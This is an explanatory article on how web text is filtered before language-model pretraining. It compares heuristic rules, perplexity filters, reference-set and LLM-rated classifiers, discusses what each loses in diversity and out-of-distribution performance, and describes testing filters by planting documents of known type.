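# Filtering pretraining data for language models: cleanliness, diversity and out-of-distribution performance

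## Why web text is filtered before training, and what can be lost

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It does this trillions of times. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Developers can therefore train on almost any text people have put online, but the model will also learn to predict any junk in that text.

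Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages running since 2007. The pool is the text developers collect from it before any filtering. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, reported that the archive produced about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, and that most of it was "gibberish or boiler-plate text like menus, error messages, or duplicate text" rather than natural language.

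A filter is a rule or a model that decides which documents in the pool go into training. One reason to filter is to avoid wasting compute on useless text. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a cookie notice takes as much compute as a passage of organic chemistry of the same length. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note another reason in *The FineWeb Datasets*: training on unnatural text can make a model worse, possibly because hardly anyone wants the model to produce such text. They also note that filtering too hard leaves too little text, since developers normally make only one pass or a few passes (epochs) over the data.

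### From crawl to training corpus

Most pipelines contain the same five operations, though the details differ. The first is text extraction, in which software strips the HTML and tries to keep the body of the page without its menus and footers. Penedo and colleagues got clearly better models when they extracted the text themselves than when they used the text-only files that Common Crawl provides.

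Language identification usually follows, with a small classifier that guesses the language of each page. For an English corpus, this step removes much of the data regardless of quality. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lost 61.7% of its data by bytes here, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that 48% of documents remained after this step. Well-written Japanese pages are removed along with gibberish, so if a pipeline keeps 1% of the web, the other 99% was not necessarily low quality.

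Heuristic filters come next, applying hand-written rules to countable features such as length, repetition or the presence of common words like "the" and "of". Deduplication removes copies, near-copies and sometimes passages that recur across many pages. Finally, in classifier-based quality filtering, a trained classifier scores every remaining document and developers keep the top-scoring share. Developers often train the classifier to recognise a reference set, a small collection of text that they trust.

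Three well-documented pipelines show the scale of this filtering. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) filtered a pool of 200 billion documents (240 trillion tokens) down to a corpus called DCLM-Baseline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the web data used to train an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb and cut it down to FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational text.

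| What is left after each stage | DCLM-Baseline (documents) | Olmo 3 (documents) | FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 100% | 252.6 billion | – |
| Language and heuristic filters | 19.9% | 38.8 billion | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | 13.7% | 9.7 billion | 20 trillion |
| Further heuristic filters | – | – | 15 trillion |
| Quality classifier | 1.4% | scores only, no cut yet | 1.3 trillion |

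A filter's retention rate, the share of its input that it keeps, differs depending on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. DCLM-Baseline contains 1.4% of its pool's documents but 1.6% of the pool's tokens (3.8 trillion of 240 trillion). Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the same filters on a small random sample in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* and kept 2.1% of the tokens, perhaps in part because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

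The order of the steps also varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, puts exact deduplication near the start, where it reduces 245 billion pages to 97 billion. Deduplication also changes what kind of text is left. Penedo and colleagues at first removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots at once. This cut a snapshot from 2013 to a tenth of its size, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the discarded pages after duplicates among those were removed. The pages that had been kept contained more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately and adopted that method because it gave a better model.

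### Cleanliness and diversity

Cleanliness is how free a corpus is of junk, by some stated measure. Junk is text of little or no use for the intended model, such as random strings, scrambled words and boilerplate. Diversity is how widely the corpus covers topics, formats, styles and groups of writers, and how little of it is redundant. Filtering often improves both, as when it deletes ten thousand copies of one cookie notice. But if the measure of cleanliness actually measures similarity to one kind of good writing, filtering by it can reduce diversity.

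Suppose a filter scores five web pages by how closely they resemble textbook prose: a textbook chapter on photosynthesis, an online casino's advert, a forum thread about a leaking tap, a recipe for lentil soup, and some posts in African-American English. The chapter will score highest. The thread, the recipe and the posts aren't textbook prose, so an advert written in tidy full sentences can outscore all three. No threshold would then remove the advert and keep the other four pages.

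Something close to this happened with a Turkish corpus. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a quality score that gave gambling and adult pages a 0 and held most advertising below 3, so the developers planned to keep only pages with a 3 or more. Then they looked at the rejected pages with a score of 2. Most were genuine news, stock-market reports, recipes and articles, and the developers let them back in. (Warning words had misfired as well: "bet" sits inside "Betondan", Turkish for "from concrete".)

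Simple rules applied early in filtering can remove useful technical text. Formulas contain few letters, so a rule that catches garbled pages by their lack of letters also removes mathematics. Reflection's engineers applied the customary thresholds to the web mathematics, code and science they had already selected for Beam, partly with the company's own model-based judges. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in total, or 13% of the unique tokens in the training mix. These figures count only text the engineers wanted to keep. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the customary rules kept 32.6% of its documents and a loosened set kept 87.3%. This gap alone does not prove the paper's claim that the old rules discard too much useful text, because looser rules also admit more junk. The next filter in the paper's pipeline removed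 about a third of what the loosened rules had let through.

Filtering can remove groups of writers as well as topics. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cite two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because readers might think it refers to how informative or comprehensive a text is. They call the criteria that the filters actually use "inherently ideological".

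### Loss, accuracy and "out of distribution"

Two kinds of number show what a corpus has done for a model. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and lower is better. Perplexity is $e^L$, the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. With the tokenizer that Mohri and colleagues used, blind guessing over the whole vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8, a perplexity near 49,000. A model with a billion parameters, trained on a small unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, got down to 3.37, a perplexity of about 29.

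Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. A standard test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects. Guessing earns points on such tests, so DCLM also rescales accuracy $a$ against the guessing rate $g$, as $(a-g)/(1-g)$, and averages the result over 22 tasks to get a score called CORE. If each question has four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes 0.2. Loss gives smoother measurements than accuracy, but accuracy is closer to what people want from a model, and the two do not always agree.

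A model's performance is always measured on some particular text or task. A distribution here is a population of texts from which one draws samples, such as the pool of unfiltered web text, Wikipedia or exam questions. In-distribution performance is performance on text or tasks like those that developers selected the training data to resemble. Out-of-distribution performance is performance on text or tasks that differ from the selected training data in a stated way, and the phrase has no meaning unless that difference is stated. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), mentions keeping some "out of distribution" documents on purpose, meaning documents that were unlike the reference set but ordinary in the pool.

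Penedo and colleagues found that their models trained on FineWeb-Edu tend to have lower perplexity on Wikipedia and academic papers than those trained on plain FineWeb, but the reverse tends to be true on Reddit and on tweets in African-American English. Asking which corpus is better "out of distribution" isn't useful, because Reddit is much further from FineWeb-Edu than from FineWeb.

Two text distributions can differ in two ways. Let $x$ be the text so far and $y$ the next token, so that $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a corpus with fewer recipes contains "preheat the oven to" less often, but the same words follow it. In a conditional shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes because the text is false or mislabelled. Mohri and colleagues give the example "The capital of France is Copenhagen" and expect that a model trained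 on enough copies of this sentence will learn the wrong capital.

Mohri and colleagues hypothesize that language models withstand covariate shifts well but are harmed by conditional shifts. If so, the usual filters mostly address the less harmful kind. None of the five operations checks statements against the facts, so a well-written page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France can score as well as one that gives Paris. To estimate how common such text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages matching rare keywords from MMLU questions, then had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the right answer. Astronomy averaged 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 refuting ones, while world religions averaged 5.89 supporting pages and no refuting ones. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the check was small and covered exam topics with rare keywords,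 where one would not expect falsehoods to be concentrated. They might be more common in subjects such as diet advice.

### From rules to classifiers

C4, the corpus that Raffel and colleagues released in 2019, was filtered with published rules. The rules removed any line that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and any page that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (probably code), or a word from a public list of obscenities. About 750 gigabytes of a month's crawl remained. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) later released one version filtered without the word list and another with no cleaning beyond language identification, so that outsiders could see what the rules had removed.

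A year after C4, OpenAI used a learned filter for GPT-3. It filtered Common Crawl by similarity to its reference set, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) gives the discarded share as 98.7%. Later projects returned to rules. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's model Gopher, describes filters for text quality and repetition, and each successive stage of the pipeline improved the model's results. RefinedWeb adopted Gopher's rules in 2023. In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues also chose not to use a quality classifier, citing the arguments of the Gopher and RefinedWeb projects.

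Classifiers came back into use the same year. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. Filtering with the small model raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The DCLM team tried seven further filters on top of RefinedWeb's rules. The best was a simple text classifier trained to recognise instruction-style answers and explanatory Reddit posts, which raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 30.2. Three of the seven scored below the rules alone, two of them by so little that it may be noise.

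Recent pipelines rely less on a single score. *Olmo 3* sorts its web pages into 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 tiers of documents with similar quality scores. Its developers can then discard the lowest tiers and upsample the best, showing those documents to the model more often. Reflection separates mathematics, code and science from the rest before applying any rule-based filters.

Filtering raises three questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. The first is whether a filter removes what it should. Checking this takes more than a retention rate, because someone has to know what the documents were. One way is to plant documents of known type (injected documents) and count how many get through. The second is whether the removed text matters to the trained model. It may not, or it may have been worth keeping, since Mohri and colleagues found that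 with enough compute, training on the unfiltered pool can give better results. The third is which kind of performance it matters for, such as performance on exam questions in textbook English or on text like the thread about the leaking tap.

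## How the main filters work and what their scores measure

A program can't determine from a page how much a language model would gain from training on it. Every filter therefore measures something easier to compute, such as the page's word count or its resemblance to Wikipedia, and misjudges pages where that measure is a poor guide to usefulness.

### Heuristic rules

A heuristic filter counts things in the text of a page and returns a yes or a no. It doesn't rank the pages that pass. The rules that later developers have copied most are the ones DeepMind wrote for Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* lists them, and a web page had to satisfy every one to stay in the corpus:

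| Property of the page | The page stays if this is |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word, and ellipses per word | at most 0.1 each |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | at most 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Words that contain a letter | at least 80% |
| Different words from a list of eight common ones | at least 2 |

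The stop-word filter requires a page to contain at least two of eight words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Almost any paragraph of English does, so passing the test doesn't show that a page is well written. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in many languages, likewise says that a page without stop words is probably boilerplate, gibberish or text in another language. Its developers built a list for each language from every word above a set frequency, because some languages have more very common words than others. German, for example, has "der", "die" and "das" where English has "the". For some languages, the source text contained so much English that many of the selected stop words were English, and the developers had to correct for this.

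Gopher's developers added thirteen limits on repetition. They removed a page if more than 30% of its lines were duplicates, or if its most frequent two-word phrase accounted for more than 20% of its characters. The limit is lower for longer phrases, falling to 10% for repeated ten-word phrases. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses the same phrase limits more than four years later.

Developers have mostly chosen such thresholds by looking at examples, but Penedo and colleagues were more systematic. They had two versions of one 2013 snapshot and knew from their deduplication experiments which version gave the better model. They computed more than 50 statistics on both and, for those that differed, set thresholds where the worse version had more pages. This gave 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training small models on the filtered text.

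In the same test, C4's rule against lines without final punctuation gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark for picking the sensible continuation of a passage, but deleted about 30% of all tokens. Penedo and colleagues replaced it with a milder rule that removes a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removed 10% of tokens. They adopted two more rules, one against pages with at least 10% of their characters in duplicated lines and one against pages where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They rejected a rule with tighter limits on frequent short phrases, which would have removed 57% of tokens and scored slightly lower than the punctuation rule alone.

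These rules respond to layout as much as to content. Suppose the recipe for lentil soup lists twelve ingredients on separate short lines and gives the method in five longer ones. Twelve of its seventeen lines, or 71%, are shorter than 30 characters, so the short-line rule removes it. If the ingredients were in one paragraph, the rule would keep the recipe. Poems and song lyrics can be removed for the same reason, and a refrain also counts as repetition. Conversely, a good article with the words shuffled within each line still passes nearly every test in the table, because its length, mean word length and stop words stay the same. In *TBDFiltering*, a paper from Google, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) call heuristic filters rigid and complain that they need constant manual tuning.

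Rules can use properties of a whole page, such as how much of it consists of one word, more easily than many of the learned filters described below, which work from single words and short phrases. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) therefore applies a few hand-made rules before a learned selector. One rule requires the most frequent word to make up between 2% and 20% of the text.

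### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter replaces the counts with a small language model trained on trusted text. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a token from the four tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occur in its training text. The pipeline splits a web page into tokens and computes the perplexity of each paragraph. Low perplexity means that the page reads like Wikipedia. CCNet then divides each language's pages by perplexity into three equal parts called head, middle and tail. It needs separate thresholds for each language because the models aren't comparable. The English model, for example, had over forty times as much training text as the Gujarati one.

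To check the score, Wenzek and colleagues trained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) on each part of the English data and tested them on analogies. Accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. So the score tracks something useful, though most of the drop is between the middle and the tail.

The tail contained lists of keywords, as intended, but also valid text whose vocabulary is unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and jargon-filled specialist forums. Wenzek and colleagues therefore deleted nothing based on the score and left the choice to users. Some users did filter by score. For example, CC-100, a later multilingual corpus, contains only text with low perplexity.

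Low-quality text can also have low perplexity. *Scaling Language Models* gives this as a reason for not ranking documents by likelihood, with repetitive text as the example. When the scoring model is a neural network that reads the whole page, the next word is almost certain by the tenth copy of a sentence. Each further copy lowers the average loss, so a keyword spammer could improve a page's score by pasting the same paragraph again.

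Soldaini and colleagues compared rules with perplexity scores on the same data while building Dolma, and concluded that the two methods may pick up unrelated signals. CCNet's perplexity scores put 21.9% of the text in the most Wikipedia-like group, 28.5% in the middle and 49.6% in the least. Gopher's rules marked 15.2% of characters for removal and C4's punctuation rule marked 22.7%, but to the researchers' surprise, the proportions of the three groups did not change. If the rules had mainly caught text unlike Wikipedia, the least Wikipedia-like group would have shrunk.

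### Reference-set classifiers

A classifier learns from two sets of documents, whereas a perplexity filter learns from one. The positive examples come from the reference set. The negative examples are usually a random sample of the pool, and nobody checks whether they are bad. The classifier's score for a page is its estimate of the probability that the page came from the reference set. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that a reference set is unlikely to contain examples of every kind of good text.

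*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction of the classifier OpenAI used to filter data for GPT-3. Its positive examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books and web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and its negative examples were 240 million words of Common Crawl. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives every word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the text belongs with the positive examples.

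The filter behind DCLM-Baseline uses fastText, a small classifier fast enough to process billions of pages. FastText learns a vector for each word, and in the usual set-up also for each pair of neighbouring words. It averages these vectors over the page and uses the average to compute the probability that the page is a positive example. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) stresses how unusual the positive examples are. Some come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. The rest are questions and their top-voted answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. None come from Wikipedia or books. The negative examples are a random sample of web text that had already passed rules like RefinedWeb's. The filter keeps about a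 tenth of the documents that reach it.

"Quality" in DCLM-Baseline therefore means roughly "reads like a helpful answer to a question". A contract, a short story or a match report can be excellent and still score low. The thread about the leaking tap is more likely to pass this filter than to pass one that selects for textbook prose.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built similar filters for other languages. They trained a separate classifier for each language on up to 80,000 positive examples and the same number of random web pages. With the best filters, a model needed as little as 15% of the training tokens to match the unfiltered baseline's MMLU score. The positive examples included MMLU questions, so this result measures in-distribution performance. Messmer and colleagues checked for leaked test questions,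 but even without leaks, a filter that selects text like MMLU can be expected to help most on MMLU.

### What an ideal classifier ranks by

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple that first appeared in 2025 under another title, derive what such a classifier rewards. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of drawing document $x$ from the reference set and $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the pool. If the two piles are the same size, Bayes's rule gives the probability that $x$ came from the reference pile:

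$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{pool}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}.$$

An ideal classifier outputs $s(x)$. Since $s$ increases with $r$, ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio $r$. (If one pile is larger, $r$ gets multiplied by a constant and the order stays the same.) A page can therefore score well by being common in the reference set or by being rare in the pool.

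The following invented example has three pages. Each percentage is the chance of drawing a page of that kind, because the probability of any single document is too small to read easily.

| Page | Reference set | Pool | Ratio $r$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple answer to "why does bread rise?" | 4% | 0.1% | 40 | 0.98 |
| An ordinary how-to page on bleeding a radiator | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.67 |
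| An online casino's advert | 0.01% | 2% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The radiator page would rank first if the ranking depended only on the reference set. The classifier ranks the bread answer first because the web has so few pages like it. If how-to pages made up only 0.2% of the pool, the radiator page would have a ratio of 50 and would rank above the bread answer, even though its text was the same.

In the example, no threshold produces text with the same mix as the reference set, though people often describe this kind of filter as a way to find more text like the reference set. A threshold of $r \ge 10$ keeps the bread answers and drops the how-to pages, even though how-to pages are two and a half times as common in the reference set. A threshold of $r \ge 1$ keeps both in the pool's proportions, so bread answers make up 2% of what is left, compared with 29% of the two kinds together in the reference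 set.

Importance sampling gets the proportions right. It uses the same ratio, but draws pool documents with probability proportional to $r$ instead of cutting at a threshold. Since $p_{\text{pool}}(x) \times r(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the resulting sample has the distribution of the reference set, provided that the estimates of $r$ are good and the pool is large enough.

The distribution left by a threshold $\tau$ looks quite different. Nait Saada and colleagues write it as a reweighted version of the reference set:

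$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = w(x)\, p_{\text{ref}}(x), \qquad w(x) \propto \begin{cases} 1/r(x) & \text{if } r(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The zero weight below the threshold matters most, because it removes any part of the reference set that looks like ordinary web text. The filter therefore in effect filters the reference set as well as the pool. Nait Saada and colleagues also describe this as giving more weight to the reference documents furthest from the pool, which is slightly imprecise, because among documents above the threshold, the weight falls as $r$ rises. The shift towards documents far from the pool comes from removing those below the threshold, and it grows as the threshold gets higher.

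### Stricter filtering and the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models on filtered subsets of RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They tried several reference sets, including OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers), DCLM's combination of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations, KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-heavy web documents), OpenWebMath (6.3 million pages of mathematics) and the questions of ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. For each set, they turned documents into vectors with a small embedding model, trained a logistic regression on the vectors, and kept the top-scoring fraction $k$ of the pool. Each model had 350 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. They chose $k$ large enough that no model saw the same text twice, so repetition can't explain the results.

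Each model was evaluated on its accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference set. Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter, but with OpenWebMath it fell again at the strictest settings, probably because the selected text had become too specialised. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell at first and then rose as $k$ shrank. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained with the strictest filters had a higher loss on the reference set than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

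This is odd if the filter finds text like the reference set, because a model trained on such text should predict the reference set better. For a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, the loss on the reference set is

$$H(p_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_{\text{kept}}),$$

where the first term, the entropy of the reference set, doesn't depend on the filter, and the second measures how far the kept text is from the reference set. On this reading, a rising loss means that the kept text is moving away. A model with 350 million parameters hasn't learned its distribution perfectly, so the loss is only a rough measure of distance. Still, the second term is especially large when the kept text lacks something that the reference set has, which is what a strict cut should cause.

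To find out where the loss came from, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile by the classifier's scores and split it into deciles. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top decile and rose sharply on the bottom one. The U shape is the average of the decile curves. This is good evidence for the formula's explanation, because it shows the models getting better at one part of the reference set while getting worse at another.

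Nait Saada and colleagues argue that accuracy improves because the pool contains a lot of noise, so the reference documents that resemble the pool are probably the worse ones, and losing them does no harm. As evidence, they show that the high-scoring deciles lie closer to ARC-Easy in the space of document vectors. They also fine-tuned a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and found that the top decile of KnowledgePile helped on ARC-Easy while the full set did not.

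That supports part of the argument. It shows that the top decile is more like a science exam, but a document can be unlike a science exam without being noisy. The how-to page about the radiator is an example: it resembles the pool because the web has many how-to pages. The paper's title puts the gain down to removing noise, but the experiments fit equally well with a gain from moving the training text towards the test. Nait Saada and colleagues come close to this themselves when they conclude that such filtering is only a way to align better with downstream evaluations. (They also ran a test with scrambled documents, which belongs with the evidence on what junk does to a model.)

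The comparison with importance sampling supports the same conclusion. It used a method called CRISP, which sorts the pool into clusters of similar documents and then samples from them in the same proportions as the reference set. CRISP gave better predictions of the reference set than the classifier did, as expected from the theory. When the reference set was ARC-Easy, CRISP also gave better accuracy on that test, but when it was OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions, the classifier's strict cut gave better accuracy.

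The paper also claims that filtering can produce a better model than training directly on the high-quality data, even when that data is plentiful. OpenOrca is too small to train on, so the team first used it to select the top 20% of the pool, which they called an enlarged reference set. A model trained on that set reached an accuracy of 50.1%. The team then used the enlarged set as positive examples for a second classifier and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% for the same length of time reached 53.8%.

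The results are less surprising than the claim, because the enlarged reference set is a fifth of a web crawl, which few people would call high-quality data, and the comparison is between a filter that keeps 20% and one that keeps 1%. The earlier experiments with OpenOrca had already shown that stricter cuts give higher accuracy. The experiment would need a third model, trained on the top 1% from the first classifier, to show that filtering a second time adds something, and a large hand-picked set to show that filtered web text beats hand-picked text. It does establish that training on a reference set enlarged by loose filtering is not the best use of that set.

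Real classifiers also depart from the ideal ratio by learning accidental differences between the positive and negative examples. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than RedPajama's, and the classifier learned to treat short pages as good ones. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca documents used as positive examples didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when the negative examples were equally short. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports a similar problem in fastText, which adds an end marker to every training document and learns a weight for it as if it were a word. Because fastText averages over the page, the marker affects the score of a 20-word page much more than that of a 2,000-word page. If the marker's weight is negative, it lowers the scores of short pages regardless of their quality.

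The main results come from models with 350 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Most are on ARC-Easy, because models that small do little better than guessing on harder tests. The paper also reports results on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and RewardBench, which tests whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones. No reference set was best on every test, though DCLM's combination was a good choice for all of them. Model size may well affect how far the kept text can drift from the reference set before accuracy suffers, although the derivation doesn't depend on it.

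### Classifiers trained on a large model's ratings

FineWeb-Edu's filter replaces the reference set with a written description of what Penedo and colleagues wanted. The large model that rated pages for them, Llama-3-70B-Instruct from Meta, gave each one a score from 0 to 5 for its value in teaching at primary and grade-school level. The prompt builds the score up a point at a time:

| Point | What the extract must do |
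|---|---|
| 1 | Give some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts |
| 2 | Address education in part, though perhaps superficially or in a muddled way |
| 3 | Suit educational use and introduce key ideas from school curricula |
| 4 | Resemble a textbook chapter or tutorial, at no more than grade-school level |
| 5 | Be outstanding for teaching at that level, easy to follow and free of complex content |

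Rating all of FineWeb this way would have been far too expensive, so the pipeline uses a smaller model that imitates the ratings. An existing embedding model turns each page into a vector, and a linear regression fitted to 410,000 of the ratings turns the vector into a score. The pipeline rounds the score and keeps pages with a 3 or more. Even with this smaller model, scoring 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The threshold of 3 was a compromise, because strict filtering improves results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but worsens them on other benchmarks such as HellaSwag.

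An educational score, unlike the ratio $r$, doesn't depend on the pool. If school tutorials became much more common on the web, a reference-set classifier trained on the new web would score them lower, but their educational score would stay the same. The educational filter's criteria are also written in its prompt, whereas a reference-set classifier's have to be guessed from its examples.

Some of the wrong removals are predictable from the prompt. The thread about the leaking tap teaches people something, but no school curriculum covers it, so it would probably get a 1 or a 2 and be removed, as would most fiction and most pages about sport and commerce. Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 pages from each corpus by topic and found that FineWeb-Edu had more than FineWeb about education and about history, culture and politics. It had less about business, finance and law, about film and theatre,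 and about travel and property. Difficult pages also lose points at the top of the scale. The team aimed the prompt at school level so that the model wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The filter still moved the corpus towards academic writing, as the perplexities on academic papers showed.

The small model doesn't always agree with Llama. On 50,000 ratings held back from training, it reached an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of pages kept by the small model that Llama rated 3 or higher, and recall is the share of pages Llama rated 3 or higher that the small model keeps. If both were 82%, nearly a fifth of the kept pages would have Llama ratings below 3, and nearly a fifth of the pages Llama rated 3 or higher would be lost. The score measures only agreement with Llama, whose ratings can be wrong.

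Busa-Fekete and colleagues say that the pages a filter keeps should be much better on average than the pool, and the pages it discards much worse. A filter that kept a single perfect page would meet only the first condition. Their own method extends a large model's ratings to pages it hasn't rated, without training a small model. It groups pages by the similarity of their vectors into a tree of ever smaller clusters. Starting at the top of the tree, the large model rates a random sample from a cluster. If nearly all of the sample is good, the method keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all of it is bad, it discards the whole cluster. Otherwise it repeats the procedure on the smaller clusters inside, so the large model's ratings are concentrated where good and bad pages are mixed.

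This method needs fewer ratings only if similar documents tend to be of similar quality. When an advert and a tutorial on the same subject have similar vectors, the method has to split the data into very small clusters to separate them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens chosen this way, and across eight benchmarks these models beat others trained on random samples. They also beat models trained on data chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but the team calls that comparison inconclusive because the two filters got their ratings from different large models.

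## Testing a filter by planting documents of known type

The ratings used to train a classifier can be wrong, so checking the classifier requires documents whose type is known independently of those ratings. In a planting test, a tester adds such documents to a sample of ordinary web text, runs the filter on the mixture, and counts how many of each type pass.

### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of ordinary documents from the point in the pipeline where the filter will run. For a classifier that runs after the heuristic rules, the sample should contain only pages that pass those rules.
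2. Choose the types to plant, including several kinds of junk and several kinds of good text that looks unusual.
3. Make or collect a known number of documents of each type, about as long as ordinary pages. If they all come from one template, a deduplication step may remove them as near-copies, and the test will measure the wrong thing.
4. Run the filter with the threshold planned for the real corpus. If it keeps a top share, such as the best 10%, work out the threshold from the ordinary documents alone, so that the planted ones don't shift it.
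5. For each type, record the retention rate and the typical score percentile, meaning the share of ordinary documents that score lower.

The percentile matters because a retention rate holds for only one threshold. If a type is at the 85th percentile, a filter that keeps the top 20% will keep most of it, and one that keeps the top 10% will remove most of it.

Some junk is easy to make. Mohri and colleagues made random strings by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and joining randomly chosen ones with spaces, and made scrambled text by shuffling the words of ordinary Common Crawl pages. A tester can create encoding errors by saving text in one character encoding and reading it in another, which turns "café" into "cafÃ©". Boilerplate can be copied from real sites, and fluent but false text can be made by changing the facts in accurate articles. The good but unusual documents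 to plant depend on the intended model, and might include repair threads, recipes, poems, posts in a dialect and pages full of formulas.

Different filters miss different kinds of junk. Gopher's stop-word rule removes nearly all random strings, because the invented words hardly ever include "the" or "and", but it lets scrambled pages through. A fastText classifier that used only single words would give a scrambled page the same score as the original, because averaging word vectors ignores their order. A perplexity filter would catch the scrambled page easily, but might let through boilerplate made of common phrases.

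### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester plants 200 documents of each of nine types among 100,000 ordinary pages, then runs a classifier with a threshold that keeps 23% of the ordinary pages.

| Planted type | Kept, of 200 | Retention rate | 95% interval | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0 | 0% | 0–2% | 1 |
| Scrambled words | 4 | 2% | 1–5% | 12 |
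| Encoding errors | 10 | 5% | 3–9% | 22 |
| Adverts for miracle cures | 16 | 8% | 5–13% | 30 |
| Boilerplate | 24 | 12% | 8–17% | 38 |
| Fluent but false articles | 110 | 55% | 48–62% | 79 |
| School tutorials | 120 | 60% | 53–67% | 81 |
| Repair threads | 20 | 10% | 7–15% | 41 |
| Posts in a dialect | 12 | 6% | 3–10% | 35 |

The intervals allow for sampling error. If a type's true retention rate is $r$ and the tester plants $n$ documents, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. For boilerplate that is $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88/200}$, or about 2.3 percentage points, and the true rate is probably within two standard errors of the measured one. The table uses a slightly better approximation, which also works when the count is zero. The intervals for boilerplate and repair threads overlap almost completely, so this test gives no evidence that the classifier keeps repair threads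 more often than boilerplate. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many documents.

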